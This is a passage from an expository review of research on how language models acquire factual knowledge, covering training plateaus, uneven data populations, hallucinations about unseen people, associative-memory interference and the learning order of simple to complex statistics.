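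### A small model of the delay

The mutual dependence can be worked out exactly in a much simpler model. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, use strings of T random vectors, each with d entries. The correct output is a fixed matrix multiplied by the last vector in the string, so the model has to learn both the matrix and where to look. Let w measure how far the model's own matrix has moved toward the correct one, and let Δa be the amount by which the attention score of the last vector exceeds the other scores. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

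dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d)

dΔa/dt = w/(T√d)

At the start, w grows slowly because the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the attention. Δa does not grow at all, because with w at zero there is no benefit in looking at the right vector. The solution of the two equations is

w = sinh(t/(T√d)), Δa = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1

After 0.1 T√d units of time, w has reached 0.100 but Δa only 0.005. From then on, w and Δa speed up each other's growth, and the loss eventually falls sharply. The length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the simulations closely matched this prediction. For a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the measured plateau length grew roughly as T^0.80 and d^1.29.

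If the relevant vector appears B times in the string, it gets B times as much attention from the start and the plateau is about B times shorter. Repeating the person's full name in several sentences of a biography may shorten the plateau in the same way.

The simple model has no relation and no marginal distribution, so its loss plateaus near the starting value, whereas a language model trained on biographies first has to reach a baseline and plateaus there. The simple model also has no number of people. The closest equivalent is d, because each additional dimension gives the matrix more to learn. But the plateau lengthens only with the square root of d, while Zucchet and colleagues measured nearly proportional growth with the number of people. The simple model explains why attention and storage delay each other, but its exact exponents do not carry over to biographies.

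### Uneven populations

In the main experiment, every person was equally likely to appear. Real text is much less even, since a few celebrities appear constantly and most people hardly ever. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this with a power law, in which the person ranked i-th by frequency appears with probability proportional to 1/iᵃ. When a is zero, everyone is equally likely to appear, and larger values give the top-ranked people a greater share of the biographies. The next table gives the expected number of exposures for 64,000 people and 2,048,000 biographies.

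| Exponent a | Most frequent person | Person in the middle | Least frequent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 9,900 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 176,000 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

An uneven population shortened the plateau, and exponents between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. Most people appear less often in such a population than in an even one, yet the model can learn more in total. This suggests that the plateau's length doesn't depend only on how often each person appears in training, because making most people rarer would then lengthen it.

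People who appear often in the training data help because they train parts of the network that the model needs for everyone. The model soon stores something about a person who appears thousands of times, which makes attending to that person's name useful. The same attention then carries error signals back to all the other names.

*The emergence of sparse attention* shows this effect in the simple model. In a share p of the strings, the relevant vector is always the same one, and in the others it is random. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

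T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With 64 dimensions, repeating the vector in half of the strings cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length, and repeating it in a tenth of them shortens the plateau by 17 percent. The plateau is also shorter when the test uses only strings without the repeated vector, so repetition helps even on material that the model has not seen more often.

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a related effect. When they gave the model several differently worded biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, it became better at answering questions about everyone else, including people with a single biography. The celebrities' biographies were more varied than the others', so the effect does not come from frequency alone. Allen-Zhu and Li measured whether the model could answer questions after training, not how long it stayed on a plateau.

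In a talk on their results, Zucchet and colleagues suggest that large language models may learn to recall facts sooner because text on the internet is so uneven. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) supports this, finding that the loss falls faster when the training data are more skewed. The early progress comes from the frequent items, and the model learns the rare ones later.

### Starting with fewer people

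Having a group of people who appear often in the training data helps most while the model is on the plateau. After that, each additional biography of someone in this group takes the place of one about someone the model doesn't yet know. Zucchet and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up, training the model first on a small group and then on the whole population. The small group gets the model through the plateau quickly, and the model can then use the attention patterns it has learned for the people it sees later.

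With 128,000 people, the warm-up gave an accuracy of 94.92 percent, while training only on 83,000 people gave 63.26 percent. The warm-up result is equivalent to recalling the attributes of about 121,500 people, more than a model trained on 83,000 could have stored even with perfect recall, so the gain does not come from having fewer people to learn. The gain was also larger than that from a population that stayed uneven throughout training.

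The warm-up has to be long enough for the model to learn where to attend, but short enough to leave time to train on the rest of the population. *The emergence of sparse attention* shows another risk of repetition in a different task, where a transformer had to find a matching item earlier in its input and copy the symbol next to it. Repeating some items across training examples made it learn up to twice as fast, and repeating them within an example up to four times as fast. But too much repetition made it learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent symbol, that failed on inputs without repetition.

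Liu, Edelman and colleagues, in *Less Data, Faster Training*, also find that training on fewer examples can save computation on algorithmic tasks. They attribute this to how small data sets make the weights of different layers grow, an explanation that does not rely on attention to a particular token. Both explanations could apply to the biographies. Attention patching supports the one based on attention, but testing the other would also require tracking or controlling the size of each layer's weights during the warm-up.

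### The cost to rarely seen people

A high average accuracy can conceal poor recall of people who appear rarely in the training data. In one run with a group of celebrities, Zucchet and colleagues' model was only about 50 percent accurate on the people it rarely saw. In their talk, Zucchet and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the data it sees during the plateau. This matters little for people who keep appearing, but the model may retain nothing usable about someone who appears only in the first part of training.

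How many times a model must see a fact to learn it depends strongly on the rest of the training text. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, divided invented people into nine equal groups and varied how often the model saw each group's biographies, from 1, 2 and 4 times up to 256. When they mixed the biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of ordinary web text, the model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. At that rate, a model would learn almost nothing about the least frequent people in a population with an exponent of 0.8, although the threshold may be lower in text made up only of biographies.

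Larger models can learn rarer people. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured this with biographies of 10,000 people, which made up one percent of the training text. The people were divided into 100 groups, each appearing at a different frequency. Each model's threshold was the frequency of the most common group on which its accuracy was below 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to a power of about 1.15, so a model with twice as many parameters can learn people who are about 2.2 times rarer.

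The average loss is a poor measure of such differences because the people who appear most often dominate it. In Lu and Zhang's design, the most frequent of the nine groups supplies half of all the biographies, and the two most frequent together supply three quarters. Once the model has learned the facts about these people, the average loss is low regardless of what the model has learned about the others.

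One experiment compared training the same model in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and in a coarser 4-bit format that makes training cheaper. On biographies alone, the 4-bit model's loss was only about 0.5 percent higher, but it needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. With web text added, the loss differed by about 2 percent, and the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures. Much of this increase came from noise in the gradients, which reduces how much the model learns from each exposure. Needing a third more exposures makes no difference for people who appear often in the training data, but the model may never learn the facts about someone who appears only a dozen times.

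Adding the missing people later is difficult. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly destroys what it has already stored.

### The same order with abstract tokens

A model trained on biographies has to learn to produce both grammatical sentences and the right attributes. *Stats or Facts*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates these two kinds of learning in an artificial language. A *statistical stream* supplies generic tokens that follow fixed probabilities, and a *factual stream* supplies source-target pairs, which correspond to a subject and its attribute. A template sets the probabilities of the generic tokens and the positions of the source and target. The paper reports that models learn this language in stages, and lists hallucination as an example finding.

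In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) describe experiments with the same two-stream design. They used 100 pairs, ten templates and only three generic tokens, and trained a four-layer transformer on strings of 50 tokens for 30,000 steps. To test the model, they gave it the first half of a string, which contained the source, and had it generate the second half. They separately scored whether the generic tokens followed the template's probabilities, whether a fact token appeared in the right place and nowhere else, and whether that token was correct.

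The model learned where to put a fact before it learned which fact to put there. If it had learned the place and the list of 100 targets but none of the pairs, its loss on the target would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats, the no-knowledge baseline for this language. The parallel with the biographies is partial because this language has only one kind of fact. The model has to learn that some target belongs in a certain place, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' model also had to distinguish a request for a city from a request for an employer.

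Difficulty in one stream slowed learning in the other. Longer strings delayed learning of the place and often delayed learning of the pairs even more. More generic tokens or more complicated rules for ordering them could also slow the learning of facts, even though the facts had not changed. This agrees with the idea that a model has to find the relevant token before it can store much about that token.

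The effect of variety in the training data depends on whether the people or the templates vary. Training on biographies of fewer people shortens the plateau. In Behnia and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to recall a fact in its training templates sooner when there were fewer of them. But when each fact appeared in only one or two of the ten templates, the model often failed to recall it in the others, and longer training did not help. The exception was a design in which the fact always occupied the same place. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with an intermediate number of templates had the best recall in unfamiliar templates, but after 16,000 steps, models trained with many templates did best. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite biographies but not answer questions about them.

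Behnia and colleagues also used attention patching on a model that saw each fact in only one template. When they gave it the attention patterns of a well-trained model, it almost always put facts in the right places, even in unfamiliar templates, but it still could not recall the right ones. Recall improved only when they gave it both the well-trained model's attention patterns and its output layer, which turns the network's final vectors into scores for tokens.

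## How guesses become confident errors about unknown people

A model on the plateau will name a birth city for anyone, in the same kind of sentence that its training text uses for true facts. Its errors therefore sound confident, but in the eight-city population the model gives each city a probability of only 1/8. Asking several times would usually expose the guess, because a model that samples from these probabilities names the same city three times in a row only 1 time in 64.

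### When most people share an answer

A guess based only on population statistics can have a high probability. Suppose that 900 people out of 1,000 come from Oslo and 100 from Lima. A model that has stored nothing about any of them gets its lowest average loss, 0.33 nats, by giving Oslo a probability of 0.9 and Lima 0.1 for everyone. These probabilities are calibrated, since Oslo is the right answer for 90 percent of the people, but the answer "Oslo" is wrong for the other 10 percent, and the model gives it the same 0.9 probability for them.

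The number of errors depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always picks the most likely one, it answers "Oslo" 1,000 times and makes 100 errors, one for each person from Lima. If it samples, it makes about 180 errors, with 90 about the 900 people from Oslo and 90 about the 100 from Lima. Sampling is less accurate overall, but it gets about 10 of the people from Lima right instead of none. Asking several times also reveals much less here, because a model that samples will name the same city three times in a row 73 percent of the time.

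A false answer with a probability of 0.9 may therefore not be overconfident. Detecting overconfidence requires looking at many answers together. If a model gives each of a thousand answers a probability of 0.9 and only one in eight is true, it is overconfident. Overconfidence also raises the loss, as it did for the eight-city model that gave Oslo a probability of 0.93.

### People the model has never seen

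Zucchet and colleagues measured their biography model's loss on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in training. These people's names are unrelated to their attributes, so no model can do better on average than the no-knowledge baseline. Because the values on each list are also equally common, a loss above the baseline means the model gives some answers too much probability.

Shortly after the plateau ended, while the model was learning to recall the people in its training data, its loss on unseen people rose above the baseline, a sign that it was making overconfident errors about them. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that these errors may be a counterpart of the knowledge the model was gaining.

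An ideal model would recall facts about the people in its training data and use the marginal distribution for everyone else. Training on biographies doesn't teach this directly, because the loss covers only people in the data. If the model starts to give Lima a probability of 0.9 for someone outside the data, no training example corrects it.

The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. On average, its most likely prediction had a lower probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such errors are detectable to some extent, but describe the experiment as preliminary.

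### What lower confidence allows

A system can use this difference by declining to answer whenever its highest probability is below a threshold. How well this works depends on how the probabilities vary from person to person, as well as on their averages. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 for every known person and 0.6 on average for unknown people. If it gives 0.6 for each unknown person, a threshold of 0.8 removes all the errors about them and keeps every answer about known people. If it gives 0.95 for half of the unknown people and 0.25 for the other half, the average is the same, but no threshold can remove the errors about the first half without also removing the answers about everyone the model knows.

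Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason to expect something like the less favorable case. They study a system with limited memory that has to judge whether a plausible statement is one of the facts it has learned. The facts are random, so the system can't infer them, and they are rare among the plausible statements. Guo and Li prove that, when a logarithmic loss measures the errors, the best use of the memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, most false statements zero, and a fraction q of the false statements the same confidence as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 5 bits per fact, one false statement in 32 gets the same confidence as the facts.

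They also trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theorem predicts, the models scored some false strings in the same range as the true ones. But these models saw false strings in training and only had to accept or reject each string, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' model trained only on true biographies and had to choose among hundreds of answers. We therefore can't tell from the theorem how many unknown people would get fully confident answers from a biography model, but the theorem does cast doubt on whether a threshold could catch all the errors.

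Commercial models go through later training that can teach them to decline, and the results vary widely. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names of events, places and works, all assembled from pieces of real ones. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered as if these things existed in 7.3 to 73.3 percent of cases. Across the six models, the rate was 16.2 percent when they were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4 percent when they were asked what it meant. The models that declined most often on invented items also tended to decline more often on real ones, as one would expect from a cautious threshold for answering.

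The test contains no names of people, but *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that frontier models almost never claimed to recognize invented researchers and company founders. Smaller open models were more likely to make something up. Neither test measured the probabilities models assigned to their answers, so the results show how often models answer about unknown things but not how overconfident they are.

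### A name that resembles a stored one

When a model is confident about someone it has never encountered, a likely explanation, though still a hypothesis, is that the unknown name resembles stored names and the model retrieves their attributes. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes how a slightly altered key still retrieves a similar value. This property is useful when a user misspells a name. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three language models reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person. But the same property would lead a model to attribute someone else's birth city to a stranger with a similar name.

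The names of Zucchet and colleagues' invented people overlap, which creates many chances for such confusion. The program drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000. With 64,000 people in the training data, an unseen person shares a first name with about 71 of them, a middle name with about 71 and a surname with 64. About one unseen person in five shares two of the three names with someone in the training data.

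A linear associative memory with two names shows how the error could arise. Suppose the memory has stored only that Ada comes from Oslo, and has never received anything about Ida. Ada's key is (1, 0) and Ida's is (0.8, 0.6). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap, the dot product, is 0.8. The eight city vectors are at right angles to each other. The memory is

W = s · u(Oslo) e(Ada)ᵀ

where s is the strength of the stored fact, which grows during training. For Ada, Oslo scores s and the other cities score 0. For Ida, Oslo scores 0.8s, although the memory contains nothing about her. The next table shows the probabilities after a softmax over the eight cities. The last column gives the average loss over many people with keys like Ida's, who in fact come equally often from each city.

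| Strength s | Oslo for Ada | Oslo for Ida | Loss on Ada | Average loss on people like Ida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 3.62 |

At strength 0, the memory gives both women the population guess. As it learns Ada's city, its loss on her falls toward zero and its loss on people like Ida rises above the baseline. It is always less confident about Ida than about Ada. Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in their biography model.

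A smaller overlap makes the error less confident. With an overlap of 0.2 and a strength of 5, Oslo's probability for the unknown person is only 0.28. Other stored names also affect the probabilities. If the memory has also stored, at strength 5, that Ben comes from Lima, and Ben's key is (0, 1), then Ida's overlap with Ben is 0.6. Oslo's probability for Ida falls from 0.89 to 0.68, and Lima's rises to 0.25. The probability is less concentrated on one city, but Oslo and Lima together still get 93 percent of it.

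I chose these overlaps by hand, which would be a flaw if the example were evidence about a trained network.

It shows only that overlapping keys can produce the pattern. Zucchet and colleagues predict that putting more people into a memory of the same size should move the keys closer together and shrink the gap in confidence between known and unknown people. They propose this as a test but leave it to future work, along with the question of which known people influence the predictions about an unknown one.

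Guo and Li's theorem offers a different explanation, that limited memory causes confident errors whether or not the names are similar. The two explanations are compatible, because the theorem concerns how many false statements a system accepts and the resemblance hypothesis concerns which ones. Researchers could measure how much resemblance matters by comparing a model's confident errors about two groups of unseen people, those who share two names with someone in the training data and those who share none.

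### Evidence that similar names interfere

The best evidence for interference comes from the reverse effect, in which learning a new name damages what a model has stored about old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter language model which countries a set of made-up places belong to. Some of the places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

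After fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts about made-up places with realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 10.3 percentage points. The drop was 7.2 and 3.8 points for two kinds of partly scrambled names, and 2.1 points for random identifiers. Accuracy fell more when the model's internal vectors for the made-up places were more similar to those for real cities. Kaplan and colleagues had measured this similarity before fine-tuning. With a million new facts, the drop reached 39 points for realistic names and stayed at 4 or below for identifiers.

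Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same kind of linear memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' keys. The overlap is the same in both directions, so what the model has stored about Milan should also affect its first answer about Bergadena. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only the forgetting, so their results support the hypothesis indirectly.

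Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also support this. When they trained their model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within about a hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage is probably to the stored associations, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed and a small network without attention, which had stored 8,192 pairs of random vectors, behaved similarly. When they instead fine-tuned the model on people it had already seen, but rarely, there was no such collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

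Errors in large models are harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models asked for references sometimes merge the details of several highly cited papers with similar titles, and compares this to associative memory. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces many errors to a common fragment of the input that is strongly associated with a wrong answer. A shared surname might have the same effect.

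According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40 to 70 percent of wrong answers name something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director. These errors could be guesses from population statistics, or they could come from interference, where the model confuses the person with stored people who have similar names. Interference would also often produce common answers, because the attributes of those stored people follow the same marginal distribution. Only the model's probabilities could show which kind of error it was.

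### False memories between true ones

The linear memory returns a mixture of stored answers. Other associative memories settle on one definite result, and this result can be false too. A dense associative memory represents each stored pattern as a low point in an energy function, and retrieval moves downhill from a starting point until it reaches a low point. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, study a version in which each pattern affects only the points within a fixed distance of it. Apart from a small constant, the energy at a point x is

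E(x) = −(1/β) ln Σ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − ξ‖²), summed over the stored patterns ξ

and a pattern's reach is √(2/β).

In a simple example, two patterns are stored on a line, at 0 and 1, and each has a reach of 0.8. A search that starts below 0.2 is within reach of only the pattern at 0 and ends exactly there. Likewise, a search that starts above 0.8 ends at 1. If a search starts between 0.2 and 0.8, both patterns affect it, and it always ends at 0.5, where nothing was stored. This false memory has a lower energy than either stored pattern.

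Hoover and colleagues call such points *emergent memories* and compare them to hallucinations, because they are averages of stored patterns that can exist while the memory still recalls every true pattern perfectly. Similarly, the biography model can recall known people well and still give a definite false answer about someone in between. But this is an analogy, because Hoover and colleagues ran their tests on random points and images, and the average of two birth cities isn't a city. The conditions for error also differ, since emergent memories can appear with only two stored patterns, while Zucchet and colleagues expect interference between names to grow as a memory fills up.

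### Learning to separate true from false

A model might avoid confident errors if it had an internal signal for whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied how such a signal forms in small transformers in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Each training example contained two statements, each pairing one of 512 subjects with one of 512 attributes. In 99 percent of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A false first statement therefore meant that the second attribute was random too.

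The model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. At that point, it gave the correct attribute in the second statement a probability near 1, even when the first statement was false. A simple linear classifier could separate the model's internal vectors for true and false examples only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false statement.

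The delay occurs partly because knowing whether an example is true reduces the loss by only about 0.06 nats when 99 percent of examples are true, while memorizing a subject's attribute reduces it by up to ln 512, or 6.24 nats. The truth signal also depends on the stored facts. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplest model, the attention layer combines the vectors for a subject and an attribute, which partly cancel if the pair is true but not if it is false. The combined vector is therefore shorter after a true statement, and a normalization step turns this difference in length into higher confidence.

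These results have little direct bearing on unknown subjects. "True" here means that an attribute matches the one the model has memorized for that subject, and the main experiments did not include subjects absent from training. For an unknown person, the model has no correct stored attribute to compare with. If it retrieves Oslo for Ida because her name resembles Ada's, the statement that Ida comes from Oslo might register as true. The experiments do show that a model can store and recall facts long before it has a usable signal for falsehood.

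Nichani and colleagues call the plateau the "hallucination stage," but the term covers only guesses based on population statistics, not the "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" that Kalai and colleagues describe.

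## Whether the same order appears in other networks and on ordinary text

Most of the evidence that models guess from population statistics comes from small models trained on data about invented people. Unlike that data, ordinary text repeats some facts more often than others, and the answers don't come from tidy lists. Work on other kinds of networks gives some reason to expect the same order of learning on ordinary text, but direct evidence about how large language models learn facts is more limited.

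### Strong correlations first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) models how children learn which things have which properties. Children learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, and can firmly believe false things along the way. The model is a *deep linear network*, which multiplies an input vector by two weight matrices in turn. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties. A single matrix could compute the same outputs but would learn them differently.

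A small example based on theirs has four items and seven properties. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A *singular value decomposition* splits this table into patterns, each with a strength. The strongest pattern, with a strength of √7 (about 2.65), describes the average item. The next, at √3 (about 1.73), separates animals from plants. The last two, each with a strength of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

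If training starts from small weights, the network learns each pattern independently of the others. Saxe and colleagues show that a pattern of strength s takes the time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to come within ε of its full strength, where ε is also the strength at which it starts and τ sets the unit of time. It reaches half its full strength in half that time. With ε at one millionth, the average pattern is half learned at 2.8τ, the animal–plant pattern at 4.1τ and the canary–salmon pattern at 6.9τ. The next table shows what the network gives as the canary's properties after each of these steps.

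| Patterns learned | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average, animal–plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first, learning about animals in general strengthens the network's false prediction that canaries swim. The prediction later disappears. The error is larger when a trait is common. If nine animals in ten had legs, a network that had learned only the averages for animals and plants would predict legs for a snake at a strength of 0.9. Saxe and colleagues call such errors *semantic illusions*. These errors are similar to population guesses, with a group of similar items as the population.

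The illusions depend on the network having two matrices. Each matrix learns a pattern at a rate proportional to how much of it the other has already learned, much like the attention and value weights in Nichani and colleagues' model, so a slightly stronger pattern is learned much earlier. In a network with one matrix, all patterns approach full strength at the same pace and are half learned at 0.69τ. Its output for the canary is always a scaled-down copy of the right answer, so it never predicts that the canary can swim.

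The formula is exact only for a network that trains on squared error and whose outputs are not probabilities. The inputs must also be uncorrelated and equally strong, so the formula does not directly cover a population in which some people appear a thousand times more often than others.

### Simple statistics first

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found a similar order in larger, nonlinear networks. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) reasoned that if a network has not yet learned to use a feature of its training data, removing that feature should make no difference. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained three more copies with the same starting weights on imitations of the photographs, and tested all four on real ones.

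In the crudest imitation, the images in each class matched the photographs' average pixel values and correlations between pairs of pixels, but were otherwise random. For about the first 50 training steps, the classifier trained on these images was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. Classifiers trained on two sets of more realistic imitations, made by image generators, matched the photograph-trained classifier's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, then, the classifier's accuracy depended only on simple statistics of the photographs.

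In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) looked for the same order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They generated two kinds of nonsense text. For the first, they drew each token independently, according to its frequency in Pythia's training data. For the second, they drew each token based only on the one before it. The lowest possible average loss on each kind is its entropy, as with the no-knowledge baseline for birth cities. This is 2.89 bits per byte for the first kind and 2.04 for the second.

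The models' loss on both kinds of nonsense reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for the text based on single tokens and then for the text based on pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000, by which time the models had begun to rely on more complex patterns that the nonsense lacked. Belrose and colleagues attribute a later, second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a text while processing it.

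*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to interactions among more than two tokens. On artificial sequences whose tokens interacted in groups of four, the loss of a three-layer attention model plateaued twice, first at the loss of the best model limited to pairs and then at that of the best model limited to groups of three. On Wikipedia text, a standard transformer stopped improving on the simpler interactions after about 60 passes through the data but kept improving on the more complex ones.

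In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues as evidence that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones.

These experiments don't establish that models guess facts from population statistics. Knowing word pairs isn't enough to make such a guess. A model that knew only word pairs would most likely continue "Ada was born in" with "the", because "the" follows "in" far more often than any city does. The model has to recognize the phrase "was born in" to match how often each city appears as a birthplace, and it also has to use the name to predict the right city. The order from simple to complex statistics suggests that models learn to use the phrase before the name, but these experiments did not separate the two steps.

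### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues' own experiments are more directly relevant to how models learn facts, because some of their tasks require stored knowledge. They tested checkpoints of nine language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combined several simple operations. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

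The order was similar across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on strings of letters and finding a fact in a given passage. Logic came next, then simple world knowledge, then multi-step arithmetic. The agreement between models depends partly on how success is defined, because it disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

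A model can therefore find an answer in the text it is given well before it can recall one from its weights. This fits the finding that, on synthetic biographies, attention to the right tokens improves before recall does. But the scores count only right answers, so a model that answers "Vienna" when asked for the capital of France scores zero, the same as one that answers "blue", even though only the first has learned something about capitals.

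### New facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tracked how a model learns individual facts by adding invented ones to ordinary training text. They took checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, that had been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with passages about fictional people, places and events. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some only once. After each step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer in 1,800 test sentences.

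The probability rose soon after each exposure, then fell as training moved on to other text. Repeating a passage word for word gave larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot faster. After 2,000 steps, the two methods gave similar results. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. The amount of earlier training made no significant difference to the gain.

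A simplified calculation shows how forgetting can keep a model near the population guess. Suppose a person comes from one of 800 equally common cities, so the guess gives the correct city a probability of 1/800. Suppose also that each exposure to the fact adds 1 nat to the logarithm of this probability, and that the model loses half its total gain before the next exposure. The gain remaining just before each exposure then never exceeds 1 nat, so the probability at that point never rises above about 0.3 percent, however long training lasts. If the model instead keeps 90 percent of its gain between exposures, the total can exceed the 6.7 nats needed to bring the probability close to 1. So the same number of exposures can have very different effects depending on how far apart they are.

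Forgetting actually follows a power law, fast at first and then slower, so the share lost between exposures is not fixed. But the conclusion is similar to that of Chang and colleagues, who attribute poor recall of rare facts to forgetting between exposures.

These checkpoints improved from the first exposure to each new fact, with no sign of a long plateau. This is expected if the plateau on synthetic biographies is mainly the time a model needs to build its recall circuits, because a model that has read 170 billion tokens should already have them. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model learned much less steadily than the others. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some pretraining before it can acquire facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more.

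A model can give the right answer a higher probability without having learned the fact. In *FICTIONALQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, mixed with web text at a ratio of 1 to 19, and then gave them multiple-choice questions. In one test, they picked a third of the events and left out every document about them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still improved on questions about those events, almost as much as on questions about the others. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement.

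Part of the gain must therefore have come from learning what such events and answers are generally like, or from overlap between the stories, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues think was greater than they had intended. Some of the gain that Chang and colleagues found could have a similar source. Measuring how much would require test sentences about subjects that never appeared in training, like the unseen people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment.

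### Biographies mixed into web text

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports the clearest sign of population guesses in models trained partly on ordinary text. The experiments trained a 70-million-parameter model from scratch on web pages mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. The biographies made up a different share of the text in each of the three runs below, but the length of training was adjusted so that each biography appeared about 400 times in every run.

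| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Correct attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 64 billion | 0.5 percent |
| 40 percent | 32 billion | 39.7 percent |
| 80 percent | 16 billion | 87.1 percent |

Random guessing from the lists of attributes would get 0.44 percent right. The model in the first row did little better, even after 400 exposures to each person. With the share still at 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even when the 70-million-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens and saw each person about 3,000 times.

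The models trained on biographies gave about as many correct answers as they would have by guessing from the list of possible answers for each attribute. In the first run, the model got 1.12 percent of majors, 0.63 percent of birth cities and 0.43 percent of universities right, while guessing would give 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33 percent. In a related experiment, a 410-million-parameter model trained only on web text scored 0.00 on every attribute, while the same kind of model trained with too small a share of biographies scored close to the guessing rates. The models trained on biographies had learned which answers were possible but almost nothing about which answer belonged to which person.

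This is consistent with guessing from population statistics, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the models had the right probabilities. As with the eight cities, a hedged guess is right as often as an overconfident one.

The change from guessing to recall is abrupt. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a 410-million-parameter model got 39.8 percent of attributes right if the biographies covered 720,000 people, but only 1.2 percent if they covered 800,000. Similarly, at a fixed share of biographies, accuracy stays near zero in small models and rises above 60 percent once the model passes a threshold size.

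The paper explains these thresholds by competition for limited storage. Suppose a model can store M units of information, and each fact makes up a fraction f of the training examples. Storing one more unit about facts lowers the average loss in proportion to f. Storing one more unit about web text lowers it too, but by less and less as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), the benefit of one more unit is proportional to M^(−α−1). The best use of storage is to ignore the facts until this benefit drops below f, so the threshold frequency is proportional to

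1/M^(α+1)

The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283 and therefore a predicted exponent of 1.283, close to the measured exponent of about 1.15.

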